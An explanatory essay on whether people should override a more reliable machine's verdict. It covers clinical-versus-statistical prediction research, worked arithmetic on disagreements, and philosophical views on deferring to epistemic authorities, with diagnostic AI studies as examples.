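# When to override a more reliable machine: the principle against correcting a better source with a worse one

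## The principle and the terms it needs

For many decisions, the answer can now come from either of two sources, a trained and experienced person or a machine. "Machine" here covers any formula, statistical model or AI system that gives a verdict or recommendation on a case, from a scoring sheet that a clerk totals by hand to a large language model. The principle against correcting a better source with a worse one applies when the two disagree. If the machine is right more often than the person on questions of that kind, a person who regularly replaces the machine's answers with their own will get fewer right over many cases. *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, a chapter of a 2005 book by the philosophers Bishop and Trout, defends the principle in this long-run form. Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic, but people disagree about whether a careful person can avoid the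 loss by choosing the right cases to override.

Suppose an emergency doctor suspects that a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lungs. A diagnostic system working from the same record ranks a strained muscle as the most likely cause. Over the past year, the system has been right more often than the doctor. Should the doctor defer to the system?

There is now a real example of a machine with a better record than doctors. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave the written records of 76 emergency patients to two doctors and to a preview version of o1, a language model that OpenAI first released in 2024. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* described the test when the journal *Science* published it in April 2026. At triage, the first sorting of patients on arrival,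 the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one about 67 percent of the time. The two doctors did so about 55 and 50 percent of the time, according to Hoodline's *Boston’s New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026), and the gap shrank as more information was added to the chart.

### Reliability belongs to a class of cases

Reliability is the share of cases in a stated class that a source gets right. *Strategic Reliabilism* (Bishop and Trout, 2008) defines it as the ratio of true judgments to all judgments over the range of problems that a reasoner can expect to face. Nobody can check that whole range, so people test the source on a representative sample and treat its score as an estimate of its reliability.

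A source is either right or wrong about a single patient, so the 67 percent describes a group, and every patient belongs to many groups. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, illustrate this with the chance that Meehl, then aged 75, would die within the year. Life tables for white men of 75 give one figure. A damaged heart valve raises it, a five-mile daily walk and having given up smoking lower it, and a thickened heart muscle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its own class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that still holds enough cases for a stable frequency. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory as it stands, because stability is a matter of degree. The classes also multiply quickly, since ten yes-or-no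 facts divide a population into 1,024 groups.

The claim that a machine is more reliable is therefore incomplete until one names the class of cases, because the ranking can change from one class to the next. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared prison psychiatrists with a count of 21 background factors in forecasting which Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole. Forecasts of success based on the count were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for two psychiatrists. But the count was more accurate in forecasting failure, at 69 percent compared with their 30 and 51 percent. These are Meehl's figures, which Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. They probably make the psychiatrists look better than they were, because the psychiatrists set aside an unknown number of prisoners as doubtful, while the count was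 used for everyone.

Medicine today has a similar split between tasks. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors still do better than AI at weighing treatment options. A system's record in diagnosis therefore doesn't show how reliable it is at choosing treatments.

Comparing two sources also requires testing both on the same cases. Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which the human judgments and the formula's predictions were about different people, since one group might have been easier to judge. They also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to answer but the formula always gave an answer.

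### Override and statistical prediction rules

Overriding a machine means acting against its verdict, which Bishop and Trout call "defection". A doctor who thinks the system is wrong but follows it anyway has disagreed with it without overriding it. Selective override means overriding the machine in some disagreements and following it in the rest. Nearly everyone who overrides intends to do so selectively.

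Much of the older evidence concerns one simple sort of machine, the statistical prediction rule: a fixed formula that turns coded facts about a case into a prediction. A common form is a weighted sum,

P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄,

where each c is the value of one fact, or cue, and each w is the weight that the formula gives it. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, use the example of a rule for red Bordeaux wine. Its cues are the age of the vintage and some facts about the region's weather, and its authors chose the weights to fit past prices. The rule accounts for 83 percent of the variance in what mature bottles fetch at auction. The cues need not be measurements. A rule for predicting who will benefit from electroshock therapy takes in a clinician's rating of the patient's insight into their own condition, so a human judgment can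 be an input even where a formula does the combining. A language model that reads a free-text chart is a machine in the wide sense but not a statistical prediction rule, because no one has first coded the chart into a short list of cues.

### From Meehl's book to the AI systems of 2026

The question took its modern shape in 1954, when Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula makes better forecasts from facts about a person. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) later restated the main ground rule for this comparison, which was that both should work from exactly the same data. In practice the clinicians often had more. In one of the studies Meehl reviewed, counselors at Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students from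 test scores, personality inventories, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. A clerk put two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. For men, the equation's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 and the counselors' at 0.35. For women, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counselors.

Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later concluded that even the exception rested on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Meehl was nonetheless cautious in the 1954 book. Nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he complained that he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were. The pattern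 held in the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl counted by 1996, of which 64 favored the mechanical method, 64 came out roughly even and 8 favored the clinician.

Practitioners' one strong reply was that no formula existed for most of their daily work. Grove and Meehl conceded that one cannot use a formula one does not have. Language models have largely removed this excuse, because they take in the notes that a hospital already keeps. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the Boston study, singled out the model's success with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The study's abstract, which MedicalBrief reprints, concludes that such models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" and calls for trials that follow patients forward in time.

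In October 2026 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system, which imitates a panel of experts and works through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). The comparison took place in a controlled simulation (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026), so it covers only part of medicine. But a doctor who disagrees with such a system can no longer assume that the disagreement is evidence against the system.

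### A thousand cases

Suppose that a person and a machine each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The machine gets 900 right and the person gets 800 right, and their errors are independent.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| **Machine wrong** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A gap of this size is realistic. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which loan officers had to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time, against 82 percent for a statistical method.

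Errors are independent when knowing whether the machine got a case right doesn't help predict whether the person did. Here the person is right in 80 percent of the 900 cases that the machine gets right (720) and 80 percent of the 100 that it gets wrong (80). Real errors often overlap, because the same unusual symptom can mislead both a doctor and a diagnostic system. If the person failed on every case that the machine failed on, the person would never be right alone, and the machine would be right alone in 100 cases. If they never failed on the same case, the machine would be right alone in 200 cases and the person in 100. The overlap changes the number of disagreements, but the machine is always right alone in 100 more cases than the person, because it is right in 900 cases overall and the person in 800.

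If their errors are independent, the two disagree in 260 cases: 180 in which only the machine is right and 80 in which only the person is. In another 20, both give the same wrong answer, so no disagreement reveals the error. Always following the machine gives 900 right answers, and overriding it in every disagreement gives 800. Selective override gives between 720, if the person overrides only when the machine is right, and 980, if the person overrides only when it is wrong, so overriding can add at most 80 right answers.

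### Belief, act and policy

People arguing about whether to override a machine tend to treat three questions as one: what to believe about a case, what to do in it, and what policy to adopt for all cases.

Belief depends on the evidence alone. If nothing else sets the disagreement over the chest pain apart, the chance from the table that the machine is right is 180 in 260, or about 69 percent, and the doctor should think a clot less likely than not. Grove and Meehl defend this step from the group to the patient against an objection some people raise, which Bishop and Trout trace to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. If 99 cards in 100 are red, the next card is still either red or not, and the other 99 cannot change it. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded or a revolver with one loaded.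 The prisoner has an excellent reason to choose the second gun, even though the game will never be repeated.

The right action also depends on the stakes. A 31 percent chance of a clot in the lungs is ample reason to order a scan, so the doctor may sensibly act against a verdict while believing it is probably correct. A doctor can also accept a model's diagnosis but refuse its recommendation. Peter Brodeur, another author of the Boston study, warns in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might name the right disease and still propose needless tests that expose the patient to harm.

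A policy has to be fixed before the cases arrive. A hospital can't usefully tell its doctors to override only when they are right, because they can't know at the time which overrides those are. A usable policy has to refer to something visible at the time, such as the type of case or how sure the doctor feels, and it will produce some errors that look foolish afterwards. *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes Bishop and Trout's position as being that one must tolerate local errors for the sake of fewer errors overall. They compare the choice to that of an alcoholic, who can sit at the bar rehearsing reasons to abstain or can stay out of the bar. Life insurers already do something like this. According to Grove and Meehl, when an examining physician's recommendation goes against a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the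 finding.

### The main views

People disagree about overriding partly because they are not all answering the same one of these questions. Bishop and Trout are mostly concerned with policy, and advise strong resistance to overriding any rule that tests have shown to be more reliable than human judgment. On the preemption view, an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons rather than be weighed with them. On the total evidence view, the verdict is strong evidence to be weighed with everything else one knows. Defenders of selective override point to private information, which the person has and the machine lacks, such as the fact that a regular filmgoer has a broken leg and will stay home this week. Researchers who study complementarity look for ways to make person and machine more accurate together than either is alone. Skeptics about track records doubt that a machine's past reliability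 will carry over to the case at hand. Others would let a person make the final decision even if it is somewhat less accurate, because they think accuracy is not the only thing that matters.

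## The case for never correcting a better source with a worse one

Anyone who uses a tested formula has to decide whether it suits each case. Bishop and Trout think it would be absurd never to override a successful formula, but they also think people do so far too often, and their 2005 book gives a short argument against it. When a formula is more reliable than an expert and the two disagree, the formula is more likely to be correct, so habitually overriding it must lead to fewer correct answers in the long run. Bishop and Trout call this argument "intuitively powerful" and go straight on to experiments, but a few lines of arithmetic prove it.

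### Why the better source wins most disagreements

When one source gets a case right, either the other source gets it right too or the first is right alone. The reliability of each source is therefore a sum of two parts, where P stands for a share of all cases:

machine's reliability = P(both right) + P(only the machine right)

person's reliability = P(both right) + P(only the person right)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the part they have in common:

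P(only the machine right) − P(only the person right) = machine's reliability − person's reliability

This is why, in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, there were 100 more cases where only the machine was right than cases where only the person was right, whether or not their errors were independent.

On a yes-or-no question, two sources disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. The machine therefore wins 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69 percent. If d is the share of all cases in which the two disagree, the machine's share of the wins is

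½ + (machine's reliability − person's reliability) ÷ 2d

which is more than half whenever the machine is more reliable. The formula has a consequence that few people would guess. Suppose the two sources kept their scores of 900 and 800 but made more of the same mistakes, so that they disagreed in only 150 cases. The machine would then win 125 of the 150, or 83 percent. A person who seldom disagrees with a better machine may feel that their few objections deserve extra weight. In fact, for a given gap in reliability, the rarer the objections are, the more likely each one is to be wrong.

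Many questions have more than two possible answers, so two sources can disagree and both be wrong. A doctor and a diagnostic system might name two different diseases when the patient has a third. The machine may then be right in fewer than half of the disagreements, but it is still right in more of them than the person is. At triage in the Boston emergency-room test, the cases where only the model was right must have outnumbered those where only the better of the two doctors was right by about 12 per hundred patients.

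Using both methods is often proposed as the sensible approach, but a professional who does so still has to choose when they disagree. Grove and Meehl give the example of a dental school applicant. If the equation predicts that the applicant will do well and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant, even if each method can help improve the other over the years.

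Overriding the machine only some of the time also lowers accuracy, unless the person chooses the cases well. If the person tosses a coin at each of the 260 disagreements and overrides the machine on heads, they lose 90 right answers and gain 40 on average, for a total of 850. To avoid a loss, the person has to pick cases better than a coin would, and the override threshold measures how much better.

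### The two lights

People go wrong in a similar way on much simpler tasks. Ahlstrom-Vij (2019), in *Esoteric Reliabilism*, quotes an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. A subject repeatedly predicts whether a red or a green light will flash, and green comes up 75 percent of the time. Rats and pigeons eventually choose the more common option every time, so they are right 75 percent of the time. Humans tend to match the frequencies, guessing green on about three-quarters of the trials and red on the rest.

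If the order of the flashes is random, a matcher is right 62.5 percent of the time, because guess and light are both green with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and both red with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If the more common color has probability p, between one half and one, matching lowers accuracy by (1 − p)(2p − 1) compared with always guessing that color, and this is always more than zero. The rat scores higher by always guessing green, which means it gets every red flash wrong.

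The same thing can happen with a machine's advice. A doctor who knows that the system is right in 69 percent of their disagreements might think it fair to side with it 69 percent of the time. If the doctor can't tell which disagreements those are, this policy gives about 149 right answers in the 260 disagreements, 31 fewer than the 180 from always siding with the system.

But a patient has symptoms, a history and a manner of speaking that might help predict the outcome, while nothing about a random light helps predict its next color. The example therefore counts against people who override without a useful clue, and people who override nearly always believe they have one.

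### The record of formulas against experts

The arithmetic matters only if the machine is more reliable. Bishop and Trout's Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling is that, given the same evidence, statistical prediction rules are at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more reliable. Their main support is Grove and Meehl's review of 136 studies, only 8 of which favored the clinician.

Grove and Meehl looked for studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted either human behavior or matters of health. The studies they found contained 617 comparisons, on subjects from kinds of jaundice to business failures and football games. For each study, they took the median difference between the human and the mechanical predictions. They counted a win only when the difference was about as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent right, so a formula that was a few points better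 would have counted as a tie.

In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more, and in none did the formula have more information than the clinicians. Clinicians' schooling and experience made almost no difference to how well they did against the formula. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians did better, but the eight exceptions had no subject or type of clinician in common. They put these exceptions down to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

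*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the complete analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10 percent. These methods did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on how the data are analyzed.

This is very good evidence that formulas are at least as reliable as experts, but weaker evidence that they are more reliable. In about half of the studies the gap was too small to matter much, and where there is no gap, the proof gives no reason to prefer either source. Grove and Meehl would still use the formula in a tie because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a Veterans Administration case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. They add that a clinic can cheaply measure the gap among its own patients by having a trainee tally hits and misses over a few hundred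 cases.

Most of these studies also tested the person and the formula separately. They show which source is better alone, as the proof requires, but they don't directly show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and may override it. Bishop and Trout cite a smaller group of experiments on that question, in which people typically did worse than the formula would have done alone.

### Models that beat the experts they imitated

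In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked when a mathematical model of a judge would predict better than the judge. The judges were 29 clinical psychologists, who classified psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic using only their score profiles on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. Goldberg then built a weighted sum of the scores for each psychologist, choosing the weights to reproduce that psychologist's answers as closely as possible. He did not use the correct diagnoses to set the weights.

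Bishop (2000), in *In Praise of Epistemic Irresponsibility*, reports that 26 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, although one would expect an imitation to be a little worse than the original. Grove and Meehl say all 29 were more accurate. They describe the effect as small but robust, and cite a 1981 count of 15 studies that had reproduced it.

The first explanation was that people don't apply their own methods consistently. A psychologist may give a high score on one scale a lot of weight in the morning and less in the afternoon, when tired or distracted. The model removes this inconsistency by applying the psychologist's average weights every time.

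This explanation implied that the experts' underlying method was good. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan took the data from five such experiments and gave the cues random weights, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. These random formulas did about as well as the imitations, and so better than the experts. Bishop explains this by the flat maximum principle, a statistical result. The exact weights hardly matter when even the best formula can't predict very well and the cues, such as school grades and test scores, are fairly predictive and overlap with one another. An expert's knowledge of which facts to look at is valuable, but in problems like these their fine judgment about how much each fact should count adds little.

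Goldberg's result is close to a test of overriding. Each model contained only the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores. When psychologist and model disagreed, the psychologist had departed from that usual way, either through a lapse of attention or because something in the profile seemed special. Since the models were more accurate on a question with two possible answers, the proof implies that most of those departures were mistakes. Consistency would have improved the psychologists' accuracy more than any special insight they had into particular profiles. But the psychologists saw only the profiles, so the experiment can't show what a psychologist who had also met the patient might have added.

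### Why experts go on making exceptions

Experts who resist these findings usually accept that the formula will be right more often than they are in the long run, but still decline to follow it in the case in front of them. Bishop and Trout call this "Peirce's Problem", after the old worry about what anyone can infer about the next card from a frequency among a hundred cards.

Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a patient whose doctor recommends an operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die from it. The doctor answers that the patient is unique and surely doesn't want to be "a mere statistic". No patient should be satisfied with this answer, because those rates are the best guide to how the operation will go.

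The objection also defeats itself. If long-run rates have no bearing on a single case, neither do an expert's years of past success, and the expert has no more claim to belief than the formula. The long run also consists of single cases, so an expert who makes an exception at every disagreement is in effect following a policy of always overriding, which scored 800 in the example. The remaining part of Peirce's worry is how to choose the right class for a patient, which Grove and Meehl accept as a real difficulty.

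Bishop and Trout think people make exceptions because they are overconfident. In a 1977 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people had to pick the more frequent cause of death and state the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time. Even when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85 to 90 percent of the time. Feeling nearly certain is therefore a poor reason to override a more reliable source. In 2002 Bishop and Trout wrote that people always err toward too much confidence, but their 2005 book adds that this error disappears or even reverses when the questions are very easy. Overconfidence is therefore a better explanation for exceptions to hard predictions about people than for exceptions on plain matters of fact.

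Experts often don't find out when they are wrong, so experience doesn't correct their overconfidence. Bishop and Trout describe a senior philosopher who has interviewed candidates for years and is proud of the colleagues he helped to hire. He can't know whether he would have hired better ones without the interviews, because he has no comparison group. Studies of unstructured interviews suggest that he might have, since admissions and hiring officers who interview candidates predict less accurately than those who only read the files. A loan officer who overrides a formula to turn an applicant down likewise never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

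People can also explain away the feedback they do get. When the psychologist Thomas Gilovich had football gamblers record their thoughts about their bets, they spent more time on their losses than on their wins. They dismissed the losses as flukes and took the wins as proof of skill. Even good feedback doesn't always solve the problem. Grove and Meehl point out that in an earlier Goldberg study, from 1965, judges learned immediately whether each of 861 diagnoses was right, but still did much worse than a simple formula that weighted a few scores equally.

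Grove and Meehl give a longer list of reasons for the resistance, including fear of losing work and dislike of computers that compete with human minds. They think the biggest reason is poor scientific education, which suggests that better teaching would help. Bishop and Trout are less hopeful. When they show philosophers the evidence on interviews, the philosophers tend to dismiss it because it doesn't fit their considered judgment, and fifty years of published results have not changed this. Explaining why people hold a view doesn't refute it, and Grove and Meehl discuss motives only after answering 17 objections on their merits.

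### Strategic reliabilism

An expert might accept all of this and still feel entitled to the override because they studied the case for an hour, considered everything and reached the conclusion that best fitted the evidence. They might consider that good reasoning even if a crude formula would have scored higher.

Bishop thinks the question exposes a conflict between the idea that responsible thinkers have good reasons and fit their beliefs to the evidence, and the idea that responsible thinking tends to lead to the truth. For many practical problems, no workable method satisfies both. An admissions committee can read every file and argue for days, or it can add each applicant's class rank to their rank on a test and admit those with the highest totals. The second method picks better students. Bishop would keep the link with truth and give up the idea that careful weighing makes reasoning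 responsible.

He also borrows an imaginary example in which the better-informed person is less reliable. Three brothers take a quiz on which of two German cities is larger, with questions drawn from the 50 largest. The eldest has heard of all 50 and is right 60 percent of the time. The middle brother has heard of only 25. When he recognizes just one city in a pair, he picks it and is right 80 percent of the time, because famous cities tend to be large. When he recognizes both, he does as well as the eldest, and when he recognizes neither, he guesses. Over all possible pairs, he gets about 68 percent right. He therefore has a better record than the eldest, although most people would expect him to defer to the eldest when they disagree. On Bishop and Trout's view, the "better source" is the one with the higher score, even if it has less information.

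Bishop and Trout developed this outlook into a general theory, strategic reliabilism. On this theory, excellent reasoning uses limited time and effort efficiently, deals with problems that matter, and is reliable across a wide range of circumstances. They use the theory to evaluate ways of reasoning rather than single beliefs, so one brilliant override does little to defend a habit of overriding. Its practical appeal comes from what they call the Aristotelian Principle, that people who reason better tend to get better results in the long run. They present this as a fact about the world that could have been otherwise.

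Not all philosophers accept that a theory of good belief should give advice. Earl Conee holds that whether a belief is justified and whether it is advisable to hold it are separate questions. Someone who agrees with him could accept every number in this section and still call the overriding expert's belief justified. But a patient still needs the expert to be right. Bishop and Trout call it "epistemic masochism" to insist on a method that one knows is both less reliable and harder to use.

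Bishop and Trout's theory allows some overrides. Human color vision is generally reliable but less so under artificial light, and people can tell what light they are in before they judge a color. It may therefore be wise to trust one's eyes in daylight but not under a lamp. Bishop and Trout call such a division of cases "discriminable" because the reasoner can detect it before using the method. Similarly, a hospital could follow a diagnostic system except for a recognizable group of patients for whom it does badly. Each exception makes the policy harder to apply, so the gain in accuracy has to be worth the trouble.

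### Second-guessing good rules

Ahlstrom-Vij is a reliabilist, so he thinks a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For a reliabilist, a rule of thumb is only a means of getting more right answers, and it makes sense to drop one whenever another would do better. But people overestimate their ability to tell when that is. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes found in 2005 that this kind of overconfidence leads people to abandon good prediction rules. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that people who consciously aim at reliability may end up less reliable than people who follow the rule simply because it is what one does.

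Ahlstrom-Vij compares the second group to a strict follower of Kant, who doesn't consider lying an option. A clinician who likewise doesn't consider overriding the formula an option will always be as reliable as the formula, while one who regards it as a tool will sometimes override it and will do worse if most of those overrides are mistakes.

Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that it would work if people read the research and stopped overriding, as a good reliabilist would, but he predicts that many won't, because one can believe that a rule is reliable and still feel sure of beating it. Sieck and Arkes reduced overconfidence by having people answer questions about their own accuracy, study graphs comparing their confidence with their results, and then answer more questions to show that they had understood. Few workplaces could keep that up. Paying people for accuracy, or holding them accountable for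 their judgments, helps on some tasks and not on others.

His solution borrows from Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, who thought the true moral theory might do more good if only a few people knew it. An "enlightened few" would choose the rules and understand why they are good, while everyone else would treat the rules as basic and not think of departing from them.

This is probably the strongest form of the case against overriding, but people who never ask why they follow a rule can't notice when it has stopped working. They have to rely on the few who choose the rules, who are also prone to overconfidence. The proposal also depends on the empirical claim that people's departures from good rules do more harm than good. If some people in some settings choose their exceptions well, forbidding exceptions would make them less reliable.

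### The gap in the proof

The proof covers all disagreements as a group, but a person who overrides selectively claims to be right about only some of them. Grove and Meehl try to rule out selective overriding as well. Clinician and formula score the same when they agree, so if clinicians were usually right when they overrode the formula, they would beat it overall. Studies show that they don't, so their overrides must tend to be wrong. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians miss this because they remember the errors they could have prevented and forget the ones they would have added.

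This would settle the matter if every disagreement were a deliberate override. Grove and Meehl go on to concede that many, perhaps most, are nothing of the kind. The clinician has noticed nothing special and has merely weighed the same facts less well or less consistently than the formula does. A small number of good overrides could be hidden among a large number of these ordinary errors. The 260 disagreements in the example might divide like this:

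| Source of the disagreement | Cases | Person right | Machine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person noticed something special | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Person weighed the same facts differently | 220 | 50 | 170 |
| **Total** | 260 | 80 | 180 |

As before, the person working alone gets 800 right and the machine gets 900. But a person who follows the machine everywhere except in those 40 cases gets 920. Advice against overriding could do harm if people followed only part of it. Someone who gave up the 40 deliberate overrides but kept deciding the other 220 cases in their own way would get 780, fewer than the 800 they would get with no advice.

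These figures are invented, and the proof makes them no more or less likely than figures in which most of the 40 overrides are wrong. To gain anything, the person must also recognize the 40 cases at the time, without knowing the answers. Bishop and Trout think this is occasionally possible, chiefly for experts with a well-supported theory of why the formula works. Grove and Meehl would teach clinicians that the formula generally outperforms them and that they should set a high bar for overriding it. In 1996, the two knew of no study that had addressed whether clinicians who did so would beat the formula, which they considered a very important research question.

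## Should the machine's verdict replace one's own reasons or be added to them?

A decision to override usually starts with a belief. The doctor in the earlier example suspects a blood clot in the lungs because of how the patient is breathing, then learns that a more reliable system ranks a strained muscle first. On the preemption view, the doctor should now stop counting the breathing as evidence, while on the total evidence view the doctor should weigh it together with the verdict. Philosophers developed both views for human experts, whom they call epistemic authorities, meaning people much better placed than oneself to find the truth about some subject.

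### The argument from the track record

The main argument for preemption, the view that the verdict should replace one's own reasons, comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz held that a person normally has authority over others who would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, retells Raz's 1986 example of an investor who has to decide whether to sell some shares, and knows only that a financial expert makes the right decision more often. The investor could form an opinion first and then give extra weight to the expert's, but this would change the investor's mind in only some of their disagreements. The investor would make mistakes at the expert's lower rate in those cases and at the investor's own higher rate in the rest.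 Raz concludes that the investor can reach the expert's level only by letting the expert's judgment replace their own entirely.

The table of 1,000 cases shows how much accuracy the compromise can lose. The person and the machine disagree in 260 cases, and the machine is right in 180 of them. Suppose the person weighs both opinions, adopts the machine's answer in 195 of these cases and keeps their own in 65. If the machine is right as often in those 65 as in the rest, the person is right in 20 of them and the machine in 45. The person ends up with 875 right answers, which is more than the 800 they would get alone but 25 fewer than the machine gets, because they have kept some of their own errors.

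Critics of the argument mostly dispute Raz's assumption that the investor has no other relevant information. A person who overrode the machine only in cases where they were usually right would be right more often than the machine.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends extending the argument from action to belief, as she first did in a 2012 book. She holds that one should treat someone as an authority if one conscientiously judges that believing what they believe is more likely to lead to the truth than working it out for oneself. The fact that the authority believes something then replaces one's other reasons about the matter instead of joining them. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with governing oneself. People have to trust their own faculties to believe anything, and those who use them carefully will sometimes find that someone else's are better. They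 still rely on their own judgment to choose the authority.

### How preemption works

Under preemption, the doctor first judges from the system's record that it is more likely than they are to be right about chest pain. They then learn its verdict and adopt it, along with its degree of confidence. If the system estimates a 20 percent chance of a clot, the doctor adopts that estimate, even if their own was 70 percent. The doctor also stops basing the belief on their own reading of the chart. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, takes Zagzebski to mean that people's own reasons should no longer be the basis of the belief. She doesn't ask people to ignore those reasons. Some critics doubt that anyone can stop basing a belief on reasons that still seem good to them. Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs closer study.

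Keren defends preemption by asking which criticisms an adviser can consistently make. Someone who advises a patient to believe a specialist on the specialist's authority can't then blame the patient for not weighing all the evidence. Likewise, if Trevor says "trust me" and then complains that his listeners didn't check, he takes back his request. Esther, who offers her listeners good evidence instead of asking for their trust, can consistently tell them to look at the rest of the evidence too. Keren thinks that trusting someone always involves giving up some precautions, as when parents who trust a babysitter decide not to install cameras. This explains well what deferring involves, but it doesn't show when deferring is wise. Jäger adds that trust comes in degrees, so people can be less vigilant without giving up vigilance altogether.

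Although Keren accepts preemption, he thinks Raz's argument doesn't apply to belief. The investor either sells or doesn't, but a person forming a belief can also suspend judgment. In the example, someone who suspended judgment in all 260 disagreements would hold 720 true beliefs and 20 false ones, while someone who always followed the machine would hold 900 and 100. Suspending judgment would therefore avoid 80 false beliefs but lose 180 true ones, which is better only if a false belief is more than 2.25 times as bad as a true belief is good.

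Zagzebski replies that the authority can also suspend judgment, and that one should suspend judgment when it does. But if a machine computes its verdict before the person has spoken, the verdict can't reflect their disagreement. Her better reply is that how often one should suspend judgment depends on how much one dislikes falsehood compared with how much one wants the truth.

A source can also be more reliable than oneself and still be unreliable. Keren imagines that Al is nearly always wrong about some question and that Sue, a second-year student, is wrong slightly less often. Al isn't justified in believing something merely because Sue does. To believe something on authority, one also needs grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons for it.

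Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, derive preemption from a general principle about evidence. If a nurse reads a high temperature on a thermometer and then learns that the thermometer is broken, the reading is no longer evidence that the patient has a fever, though it isn't evidence against one either. Philosophers call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater. Constantin and Grundmann think an authority's belief has the same effect on a layperson's evidence. The layperson has reason to think the authority has already evaluated that evidence, and done it better, and so should no longer rely on it directly.

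In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. Suppose that a diagnostic system's report gives a patient a 20 percent chance of a clot. The report already takes the patient's pain into account, but the pain is so alarming that the patient settles on 30 percent. The patient has reason to think that 20 percent is more accurate, because the system is better at collecting and evaluating the evidence, and it is irrational to adopt a figure that one has reason to think is less accurate. The same reasoning rules out even 21 percent, so the patient should give the pain no further weight. Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of preemption, objects that the patient could give the pain some weight and still arrive at 20 percent by giving the report enough weight. Hexsel doesn't see how a reason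 could have weight and make no difference.

This version of preemption covers only evidence within the authority's field, and only if the layperson has no reason to think the authority ignored it. Hexsel also limits it to laypeople, which would include the patient but not the doctor. Jäger likewise requires a substantial gap in reliability, and wouldn't normally count someone who is right 80 percent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 percent. In the Boston emergency-room test, the model scored about 12 points higher at triage than the better of the two doctors, and it is unclear whether that gap is large enough. Raz's arithmetic requires no minimum gap, since following even a slightly better source gives slightly more right answers.

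### Adding the verdict to other evidence

Critics complain that preemption throws good evidence away. Jäger reports an argument by Katherine Dormandy. Let *a* be the fact that an authority believes some proposition *p*, and let *r* be a separate reason to believe it. Then the two together support *p* better than *a* alone does:

P(*p* given *a* and *r*) > P(*p* given *a*)

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patient has a strained muscle. The system diagnoses a strain, which it is nine times as likely to do when the patient has one as when the patient doesn't. The probability of a strain rises to 90 percent. The doctor then presses on the patient's ribs and reproduces the pain. Whatever the system's verdict, this result is twice as likely with a strain as without one, so the odds rise from 9:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95 percent.

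The doctor's calculation is correct only if the system didn't have this finding. If the chart mentioned the sore ribs and the system weighed them properly, its verdict already reflects them, and doubling the odds would count them twice. Jäger replies that *r* and the fact that an authority believes something partly because of *r* are different reasons, so a person may use both. They are different, but the inequality holds only if *r* still raises the probability once one knows the verdict, and the difference doesn't guarantee that.

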